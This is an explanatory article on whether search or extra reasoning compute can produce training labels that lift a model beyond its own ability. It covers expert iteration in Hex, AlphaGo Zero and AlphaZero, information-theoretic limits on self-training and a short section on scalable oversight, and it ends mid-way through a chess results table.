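# Can labels produced with extra inference compute supervise a model beyond its own competence?

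## What would it mean for extra compute to supervise a model beyond its competence?

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out its reasoning, draw many answers and pick one, or search through possible continuations. These slower methods use more *inference compute*, the computation used to produce answers rather than to train the model, and they often give better answers. Developers can then train the model on its own slower answers so that it learns to give equally good ones in a single pass, which is called *distillation*. Alternating these two steps could, in principle, improve a model without a better model or a human expert for it to learn from. How far this works in practice matters for AI safety as well as for engineering, because people can no longer grade everything that AI systems produce.

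The same model can be much more accurate when it answers slowly than when it answers quickly. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects with ten options per question. They cut off its reasoning at fixed lengths and recorded the option it then rated most probable, or its own answer if it had already finished. With its weights unchanged, the model got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens (word fragments), 70.8% after 2,048, and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached when it ran to the end. The content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length, since accuracy fell by 17.8 points when the researchers swapped in reasoning from a different question. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) calls the fast mode System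 1 and the slow mode System 2, terms borrowed from psychology.

### Students, teachers and labels

The *student* is the model being trained, and it is judged by how well it performs with its ordinary, small amount of compute. The *teacher* produces the *labels* the student trains on, such as moves, answers, scores, or preferences between two answers. Here the teacher is usually the same model, or an earlier copy of it, with much more compute. This restriction matters because a model can easily improve by copying a stronger one, which proves little about the value of extra compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) is stricter and reserves "true self-improvement" for cases with no stronger teacher and no new information from the environment. A game-playing program that learns from wins and losses would arguably fail that test, because the game's rules, which are part of its environment,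 determine the result.

Labels enter training either as targets or as rewards. In imitation the label is the answer itself, and training raises the probability that the student gives it. In reinforcement learning the label is a score for something the student has produced, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, wrote down both versions for a model that grades its own work. For imitation, the model draws $N$ responses to each prompt $x_i$, keeps the response $y_i^*$ with the highest score $r$, and the new model is

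$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i \log \pi(y_i^*\mid x_i),$$

which is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. For reinforcement learning, the new model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y\mid x)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where the second term is a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Take two responses that start out equally likely, one with score 1 and one with score 0. At $\beta=1$ the better response ends up with 73% of the probability, and at $\beta=0.25$ with 98%.

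The choice between answers and scores as labels matters most when the teacher is far ahead of the student. An answer can show the student steps it would almost never produce by itself, while a score can only reinforce a good response that the student has already produced. Scores have an advantage, however, where grading is easier than answering. Huang and colleagues start from the common observation that language models are often better at checking responses than at writing them.

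### Three bars

Suppose someone has one second to multiply 347 by 286. They round both numbers to 300 and guess 90,000. With pencil and paper, the same person works out 347 × 200 = 69,400, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, and adds these to get 99,242. They do this for a few thousand products, put each one on a flash card, drill until the answers come quickly, and then try products that were not in the pack.

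Did the drill work? That depends on where one sets the bar, and it is easy to slide from one bar to another. The *improvement bar* is the lowest: the student's quick answers are better than they were. The person's guess was 9% off, and now such guesses are 2% off. To clear the *matching bar*, the quick answers must be as good as the original teacher's slow ones, so the person must be right within a second as often as they used to be on paper. The *surpassing bar* requires quick answers that are better than the original teacher's slow ones, so that a second round of slow work starts from above the point where the first one ended. For Qwen3-14B on the exam questions above, a student would clear the improvement bar with anything over 50.4%, the matching bar at 76.8%, and the surpassing bar only beyond that. (Carlon and colleagues did no such training. Their figures just show how far apart the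 bars can lie.)

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), an early paper on alternating search with training ("expert iteration"), treats the teacher's performance as an upper bound on the student's within each round. On this account, a student can at best match its teacher after one round of copying. Surpassing that teacher takes further rounds. With the same extra compute, the improved student may produce better answers than the first teacher did, which gives the next student something better to copy. In the same way, the person who now knows three-digit products by heart can use them as single steps when working out six-digit products on paper.

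The bound is not quite strict. If the paper sums contain occasional random slips, a learner who picks up the pattern common to thousands of cards need not pick up the slips, and can end up more reliable than the cards. This does not hold for errors of method. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get 99,222 for the product above every time, and will drill in that wrong answer.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, ran something close to the flash-card exercise on neural networks. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, on 808,000 multiplications. When the training data contained only questions and answers, the model got 29% of four-digit by four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit ones. When it learned to write out the long multiplication first, it got 100% on both. They then removed the written steps a few tokens at a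 time, from the front, and kept training until no steps remained. The resulting model got 100% on four-digit products and 95% on five-digit ones, which meets the matching bar, or very nearly. It also got 99% on nine-digit products, where it ran eleven times as fast as the version that wrote out its steps. The method worked less well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. There, the larger model Mistral 7B scored 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after the gradual method and 68% with its steps written out, so the gradual method met the improvement bar but fell well short of the matching bar.

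The student scored only 29% when answering in one pass, even though all 808,000 of its training labels were correct. Correct labels are therefore not enough. Whether a student can learn to give in one pass the answers its teacher worked out in steps also depends on the student's size and on how training is staged. GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps for eleven-digit pairs, even with the gradual method. The experiment covers only the distillation half of the loop, because a script wrote the worked multiplications, not the model with extra compute. It also can't show a student surpassing its teacher, since the teacher scores 100%.

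### How can a model teach itself anything?

The teacher is the student's own weights run with extra compute. Its labels were, in some sense, already in the student, so it may seem to have nothing to teach.

Information theory gives this objection a precise form. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Suppose $X$ holds some information about $W$, and someone produces $Y$ from $X$, perhaps with added randomness but without another look at $W$. Then $I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$. This is the data-processing inequality: working on data cannot add information about the thing the data came from. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies it to self-training. Let $P_t$ be the model's parameters in round $t$ and $X$ the capability it is meant to acquire. The model generates training data from $P_t$ and independent noise, and the next parameters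 come from $P_t$ and those data, so

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X).$$

A round can preserve what the model holds about the target or lose some of it, and that is all. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds a cautionary case. A model that judged outputs, and that trained each time on its own earlier verdicts, accepted fewer of them in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the outputs themselves stayed the same. (The paper treats this as what the inequality predicts. Strictly, the inequality only rules out a gain, and which way a judge drifts is a further question.)

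The person with the flash cards has learned something, even though the mathematics is correct. Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the problem of logical omniscience. In most formal accounts of knowledge, anyone who knows some facts also knows all their consequences, so anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. The same people would probably be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the answer has the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that gives the answer in a reasonable time. If so, a person can gain knowledge by gaining a faster method, without learning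 any new facts.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) that thinking lets people and machines turn what they already hold in mind into a form they can use. Rewriting a Roman numeral in ordinary digits, for example, makes it obvious whether the number is even. In another of her examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 denied that 420 is 60% of 700, then calculated 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected itself without any feedback. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that self-training creates no information, and that any gain is computational because it comes from extracting knowledge that was already in the model but hard to access.

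Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and claim that computation does create information, once one measures information for an observer with limited computing power. Their motivating case is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm make a short description, while the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human, and on the classical measures it has learned next to nothing. Their alternative starts from an observer with a time budget $T$. Among all programs $P$ that run within $T$, take the one that minimises

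$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

the length of the program plus the average number of bits it still takes to specify the data $X$ with the program's help. The length of that best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure this observer can extract from it. The leftover bits are whatever looks random at that budget.

A theorem in the paper shows that a deterministic procedure can greatly increase the random part. A pseudorandom generator does this by stretching a short seed into a long string that no observer with realistic computing power can tell from noise, but such a string is of little use to a student. The evidence that a deterministic procedure can also increase structure is experimental. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. The models learned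 rule 15 almost at once, because there was little to learn, and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54 throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same compute to run, so the compute spent on making data is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it.

This answers the claim that self-teaching is impossible, since the data-processing inequality does not limit what a student can reach within its own time budget. It does not show that the supervision would be good. As its inventors stress, epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. It also doesn't measure whether the data is true. A set of multiplication flash cards that gives 7 × 8 as 54 contains about as much learnable structure as a correct set.

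More thought can reveal some errors of this kind. A person who misremembers seven times eight can add up seven eights, get 56 and notice the mistake. But more thought cannot supply the result of an experiment that the training data never described, or correct a mistake that fits everything else the model holds. These have to come from outside. The proof in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* allows for this, since it assumes a closed loop, and the paper names external data and ground-truth checks as things that break the assumption. The rules of a game, running code, an answer key or a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) can provide such a check, but a majority vote among a model's own answers cannot, however many answers it counts. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement in general,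 but accepts that search can bring out different parts of the information a system already has. The paper's central issue is whether anything can still prove the system's current model wrong.

### Where human labels run out

People have usually supplied the labels for work that no rule or program can check. The search for ways to extend or replace their judgement is called scalable oversight, which LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page defines as reliable supervision of AI outputs even as AIs become smarter than humans. The emphasis has shifted from a shortage of labels to a shortage of human competence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant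 skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds both problems with AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review their work and can operate outside the reviewer's expertise.

If the problem is a shortage of labels, a teacher with extra compute only has to be about as good as the people it replaces. A shortage of competence is harder to fix, because the labels have to be correct on questions that people can't judge. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, note that even the best experts know a single narrow area, and propose using weaker labels, in which an expert only rules out a wrong answer. Another option is to give people AI help, but the results so far are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which simple forms of assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. According to *Comprehension Audits*,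 no leading AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production as of October 2026.

Labels that require only compute are therefore attractive, but their effect is hard to measure. Finding out what level of competence a student has reached requires correct answers to compare its work with, and nobody has those in the domains where overseers most need help. So researchers mostly test the idea on tasks with a known answer or a clear winner. Applying their results to work that nobody can grade means assuming that the teacher's labels stay correct there too.

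## How does search turn a network into its own teacher?

In 1959, long before neural networks could play board games well, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that learned from its own search. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose its move assuming that each side would play for its own best score. The score was a weighted sum of simple features, such as the difference in pieces. After each move, the program looked ahead again and used the resulting score as a label for the previous position. If the label was higher than the score it had saved for that position, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it.

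The same weighted sum produced both scores, but Samuel argued that the second was better because the quality of the sum matters less the further ahead it is applied. For example, a count of pieces is misleading halfway through an exchange but fairly informative once the exchange is over. He also noticed that the two scores could match and still be useless, as they would if the sum only counted the squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing one term, the piece advantage, so that the program could not alter it. He remarked that reversing this term's sign would make the program get better and better at giving its pieces away. After 28 practice games, the program was approaching what he called better-than-average play.

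Another version of Samuel's program stored positions together with their look-ahead scores. When a later three-move search reached a stored position, the stored score already came from a search three moves further, so the search was in effect six moves deep. This is a simple form of the loop of search and training, but the program could reuse a label only when exactly the same position came up again. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played openings very well but had hardly improved in the middle game, where Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many. A neural network can avoid this limit because it can apply what it has learned to positions it has never seen.

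### Judging a move by playing the game out

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, replaced Samuel's weighted sum with a network. They tested it on Hex, using a 9 × 9 rhombus of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones. The first to connect their two opposite edges with an unbroken chain wins, and there are no draws.

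The teacher was *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which estimates how good a move is by playing out the rest of the game many times with quick, more or less random moves. The rules determine who won each time. A single result is weak evidence about the move, but averaging several hundred gives a useful estimate, even though both sides play badly.

The search keeps a tree of positions, which at first contains only the current one. Each simulation starts there and chooses moves until it reaches a position outside the tree. It adds that position to the tree, plays the game out from there, and records the result at every position along the path. Moves that do well get more simulations, so the tree grows deepest below them. Replies that do well for the opponent also get more simulations, so a move's average result comes to reflect good replies more than random ones. When the simulations run out,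 the program plays the move it has tried most often.

While walking down the tree, the search has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied the usual rule, known as UCT. In position $s$, take the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

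Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and $r(s,a)$ is the number of wins that followed. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the constant $c$, which shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

Take a position with three legal moves after 100 simulations, with invented numbers and $c=1$:

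| Move | Visits | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 28 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The next simulation goes to B. A has the better record, but B has had fewer than half as many trials, so its worse record could still be bad luck. If the search stopped here, it would play A.

### What the student copies

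Anthony, Tian and Barber began each round by having the student network play against itself. They took only one position from each game, because positions from the same game resemble one another, and ran a search of 10,000 simulations on each. The search result became the position's label. They then trained the network to predict this label from the board without searching.

In the example above, the obvious label is "A", the move the search would play. The alternative is to use all the visit counts, so that the target for each move is

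$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

which gives 60% for A, 28% for B and 12% for C. The network's own probabilities $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ then have to come as close to these as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log\hat\pi(a\mid s).$$

Visit counts contain information that the chosen move leaves out. Suppose the visits to moves A, B and C divide 34, 33 and 33 in one position and 98, 1 and 1 in another. The chosen-move label is "A" in both, but a student that plays B loses almost nothing in the first position and probably loses the game in the second. Training on visit counts penalises the second mistake far more heavily, so a network with limited capacity learns to get the important decisions right.

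Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a network on each kind of label. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn results between players into a scale of strength. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

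or 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of games, and the margin of error here runs from 55% to 59%. Only differences in rating mean anything, because one can add the same number to everybody's rating without changing a single prediction. The scale also assumes that a player who beats B, where B beats C, will beat C as well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors this fails completely and the ratings say nothing.

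The two networks show that a student's accuracy in predicting its labels is a poor guide to how well it plays, so a direct match is better evidence. After further training on positions from its own games, the visit-count student won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned to imitate. This suggests that one pass through a network could play about as well as a search with 10,000 simulations per move, though not that the student was better, since the result is well within what chance would produce between equal players. That meets the bar for matching the teacher in a single round. Some of the random errors in the search's labels may also have averaged out in training.

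Visit-count labels have since become routine. Soemers, Piette and colleagues used them as the standard target in experiments on fourteen board games (*Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, 2020).

### Putting the student inside the search

So far this is ordinary imitation, and it would end with a fast copy of a mediocre player. Expert iteration goes on to use the copy to improve the original. Anthony, Tian and Barber added a term to the search's rule for choosing moves, so that it now maximises

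$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)+w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1},$$

where $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the student gives to the move and $w$ is a weight that they chose by experiment.

Suppose $w=100$ and the student has learned the proportions from the example, 60%, 28% and 12%. The new term's bonuses start at 60, 28 and 12, far above the maximum win rate of 1, so early simulations divide among the moves in roughly those proportions. After 100 simulations each bonus has fallen to about 1, and after 10,000 to about 0.01, by which time the win rates determine which move is simulated next. The new search begins roughly where an old search of the same position would have ended, and uses its remaining simulations to check and correct that result. It gets the same head start at every later position in the tree, including positions that no earlier search visited.

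The search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the plain search. Consulting the network made each simulation take about twice as long, so the natural comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of its games against the original. The guidance was worth about 600 Elo points, and the doubling about 40. These figures leave out the compute used for training, including the 10,000 simulations needed to label each position in the training set. But that work is done once, and the network then improves the search at every move of every later game.

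The improved search then labels new positions, the student trains on those labels, and the cycle repeats. In later rounds, the researchers gave the student a second output, an estimate of its chance of winning from a given position. The search used this estimate alongside its played-out games.

*Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, the same three researchers' blog post about the work, compares the student to a chess player in a blitz game and the teacher to the same player with plenty of time. It also suggests why the labels are so good. In ordinary self-play, a move gets reinforced if it beats one opponent, the current network. A search recommends a move only after trying many replies and finding none that refutes it, so the student learns moves that hold up against many possible opponents. In the researchers' experiments, expert iteration did considerably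 better than reinforcement learning from self-play without a search.

The final program beat MoHex 1.0 in 75.3% of games, with both sides running the same number of simulations per move. They did not use equal compute, because only the new program ran a neural network. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, using hand-built mathematical analysis of the game and a playout policy trained on human games. The new program started with only the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, follows the same basic scheme.

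### Two limits on each round

According to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, how fast the loop improves depends on how far the teacher is ahead of the student and how close the student comes to the teacher after training.

Imitation can fall well short of the teacher. In 2014 Guo, Singh and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tried a similar kind of teaching on seven Atari video games. Their teacher ran up to 10,000 simulations per decision, which took it several seconds. Their student was a network that needed about a ten-thousandth of a second. For each game they collected 800 playthroughs' worth of labels, using the chosen move as the target. These are the scores of their best student and of the search:

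| Game | Student | Student without random moves | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,388 | 5,702 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 215 | 380 | 406 |
| Enduro | 601 | 741 | 788 |
| Pong | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Q\*bert | 13,189 | 20,025 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 2,701 | 2,995 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 670 | 692 | 2,354 |

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns, because both players made a random move 5% of the time. The student got about half the search's score in Breakout and less than a third in Space Invaders. It beat the search in Q\*bert only when the search made random moves and the student did not. The student still beat DQN, the best earlier real-time player, in every game except Pong. DQN had learned from game scores without a search, so the search's labels were clearly useful.

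Part of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than a failure to learn. The search could read the game's internal memory and run the game forward from there, while the student saw only the last four screens, so the search sometimes acted on information the student couldn't see. In Hex, both the search and the student see the whole board.

Another part came from the choice of positions. If all the labels come from the teacher's games, the student never learns what to do after its own mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore let the partly trained student play and labeled each step with the action that the search selected. In Breakout this raised the student's score from 175 to 215 with the same number of playthroughs. Anthony, Tian and Barber also drew positions from their student's games.

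The student in these experiments copied at least one of its teacher's faults. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. Doing so takes longer than the search could look ahead, so the search made no deliberate attempt to rescue divers, and neither did the student. More playthroughs of the same kind would not have helped, because every label would have had the same gap. A deeper search might have found the reward. But Guo and colleagues never put the student back into the search, so their teacher was no better at the end than at the beginning. (They expected the student to score below it, and were after a player that could keep up with the game in real time.)

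The other limit, the teacher's lead, tends to shrink as training goes on. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, measured this on 9 × 9 Hex by giving one network 800 simulations of tree search per move at three stages of its training. Near the start, the network was 481 Elo points stronger with search than without it. The lead fell to 244 points about halfway through training and 171 at the end. Over the whole run, the expected win rate of the network with search against the same network without it fell from roughly 94% to 73%.

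Some of that fall comes from the match format. To cancel out the first player's advantage, each pair of players started from every legal first move, once with each colour. Many of those first moves all but decide the game between strong players, so they split the two games whatever their difference in skill. Still, the lead has to vanish eventually, because no amount of search can help against perfect play. Other researchers had already worked out how to play 9 × 9 Hex perfectly from the opening position.

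Small differences between teachers also add up over many rounds of training. Anthony and colleagues compared a simple search, which plays games out using the network's fixed choices, with one that keeps adjusting those choices as it goes. With the same network, the adaptive search was only about 65 Elo points stronger on average. They then used each search to train a program from scratch, and played both programs against MoHex 2.0. The program trained with the adaptive search won 375 games to 273, while the one trained with the simple search lost 540 to 108, a gap of more than 300 Elo points between the two programs.

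### Overtaking an earlier teacher

In the 2017 Hex experiments, networks from later in training, playing without search, beat networks from earlier in training that used search, so later students did surpass earlier teachers. The only outside information came from the rules of Hex, which determined the result of every game the search played out.

Jones measured how training replaces search, using about 200 networks that he trained on Hex boards of different sizes with AlphaZero's version of the loop. On the 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times more training compute played equally well with about fifteen times less search. This trade-off held down to a search of a single position, which is in effect the network's own first choice. His training searches covered 64 positions per move. By his ratio, a network alone would need about 34 times more training compute to match an earlier network using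 that much search. Some of the extra compute would go into making the network larger, so the improvement would not come purely from training the same network for longer.

His best players reached almost perfect play on the 9 × 9 board after a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. He used MoHex as his perfect opponent, since it can play perfectly on boards of this size. The MoHex in the 2017 match must have been weaker, because it lost three quarters of its games with the colours balanced. Once a player is perfect, search can't find better moves, so its labels can only repeat what the student already plays.

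## How far did search-made labels carry Go and chess programs, and what did they miss?

Perfect play is out of reach on the full 361-point Go board, unlike on a 9 × 9 Hex board, so a program should always have more to learn from search. In October 2017, Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go from the rules alone by this kind of loop, and called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. AlphaZero then applied the same kind of search to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

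### Two labels for every position

AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs. For any position it gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and a value $v$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The Hex program used its network's estimates alongside games that it played out to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the played-out games. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search takes the network's value for it and stops there. On the way down the tree, it chooses the move with the highest

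$$Q(s,a)+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the values found below that move, $n$ counts visits as before, and $c$ is a constant. As in the Hex search, the network's preference fades as the visits add up.

The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) before each move. Every position in the game becomes a training example with two labels. One is the set of visit proportions $\pi$ from the search. The other, $z$, is the result of the game: 1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if not. Training minimises

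$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights.

The visit-proportion label comes from a search that relies mostly on the network's own values, so the network's misjudgements can pass into it, while the game-result label comes from the rules of Go. In the Hex search, the rules decided the outcome of every simulation. AlphaGo Zero uses them to decide outcomes mainly at the end of a game, and it saves time by resigning games that look clearly lost. To check these resignations, Silver and colleagues played 10% of the games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

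A search that relies on the network will seldom try a move to which the network gives almost no probability. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise $\eta$ into the probabilities at the root of the tree, the position where it has to move:

$$P(a)=0.75\,p_a+0.25\,\eta_a.$$

Most of the noise goes to about a dozen moves, which differ each time. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the move receives a fifth of the noise, its probability rises to about 5% at the start of the search, which can still reject it. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also picks each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, so that the games vary.

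As a further safeguard, a new network took over producing games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. An equally strong network would do that by luck about one time in 50.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but training on labels from search made AlphaGo Zero the stronger player within the first 24 hours.

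### What a single pass leaves out

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. They entered it in a tournament twice, once with its search and once as a bare network that simply played its most probable move:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, bare network | 3,055 |

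In 2015, AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a network playing without search came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, but it was 2,130 points below the same network playing with search. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the version with search. Nobody can test this prediction, though, and ratings this far apart depend on the players rated in between.

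These numbers overstate how far the student fell short of its teacher. The tournament search had 5 seconds per move, about 12 times as long as the searches that made the labels. The network may also have been too small. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how strength grows with network size and training in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same law holds for Go and chess, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were well below the best size, and networks up to a hundred times larger could have reached higher ratings in the same training time. The law may well not hold there, since Go and chess are much larger games. A bigger network also makes each simulation slower, which matters when moves are timed.

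Even so, there is reason to expect that training will never close the gap between the network and the search in a game like Go. The network has to handle every position with the same weights and a fixed amount of computation, while a search can spend all its effort on the current position. Jones drew the same distinction in discussing how training had replaced search in his Hex experiments. He had expected search to need far less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly even rate. The training compute his networks needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column.

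### When search gives bad advice

A search does not always improve on the network that guides it. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what AlphaZero's visit counts approximate. Let $q_a$ be the search's estimate of the value of move $a$. The visit proportions tend towards the distribution $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a q_a y_a-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,y),\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N},$$

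where $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of possible moves. This is very like the objective that Huang and colleagues wrote down for a language model that learns from scores, with a reward and a penalty for straying from the starting model. (The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ runs in the opposite direction.) Here the amount of search sets the penalty. With few simulations the label has to stay close to the network's own choice, and with many it can move far away.

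Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 90% and another 10%, but the second is better, and the search correctly values them at 0.4 and 0.6. With $c=1$, the formula gives the second move 28% after 16 simulations and 89% after 1,600. A student trained on the short search's label would still prefer the first move, though less strongly, while one trained on the long search's label would prefer the second.

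Real visit counts only approximate this solution. If the value estimates stay put during the search, the error in any one move's share is at most

$$\frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}.$$

Go has 362 possible moves, counting a pass. The bound is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations. After 16 it is 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. Grill and colleagues give three reasons why small searches make poor labels. If the search finds a strong move late, that move needs many more visits before the proportions reflect its strength. Proportions from a small search are also coarse, because they are ratios of small whole numbers. And a move that the search never tries gets a proportion of zero, however good it is.

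Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example in which searching is worse than not searching:

| Move | Network's probability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 1 |

Without search, a program that samples moves from the network's probabilities plays the best move, C, a fifth of the time and scores 0.2 on average. With two simulations, it tests only the two most probable moves, A and B. Both are worth 0, so it plays one of them and scores 0 every time. If the visit counts then become the label, the target for C is zero, and training lowers the network's probability for C further, which makes the next search less likely to try it.

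Root noise can lead the search to test C, but it can also worsen the choices of a network that was already right. Danihelka and colleagues instead draw the moves to test at random, without repeats, in proportion to the network's probabilities. With two simulations, this method tests C 49% of the time. The first move is drawn just as it would be if the network played without search, and the program replaces it only with a tested move of equal or higher value. If the values are correct, the search therefore cannot lower the average score. The training label assigns untested moves the network's average value instead of counting them as failures.

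They tried this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of the game's rules. On a 9 × 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new version learned reliably with two. The researchers tested the strength of both with 800 simulations per move, so the difference arose in training. On the full board with 400 simulations, the two methods did about equally well.

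Correct values are hard to learn. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that the value output has little data to learn from. A game of 200 moves yields 200 sets of visit proportions but only one result, which labels all 200 positions. If a player is losing for most of the game but wins because the opponent blunders at the end, all of that player's bad positions are labeled as wins. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run drew about 1.4 billion positions from 4.9 million games, or nearly 300 for each independent result.

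Another weakness is that the program chooses moves at random only near the start of each game, so positions deep in the game vary much less. Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, starts many of its games from positions saved from earlier games. These games are shorter, so the same effort produces more game results, and the random choices happen throughout the game. In Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, Go-Exploit needed fewer examples to learn than AlphaZero did.

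### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran one tournament that included both chess networks playing without search and programs that search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Most probable move | Best position after one move | Search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
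| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

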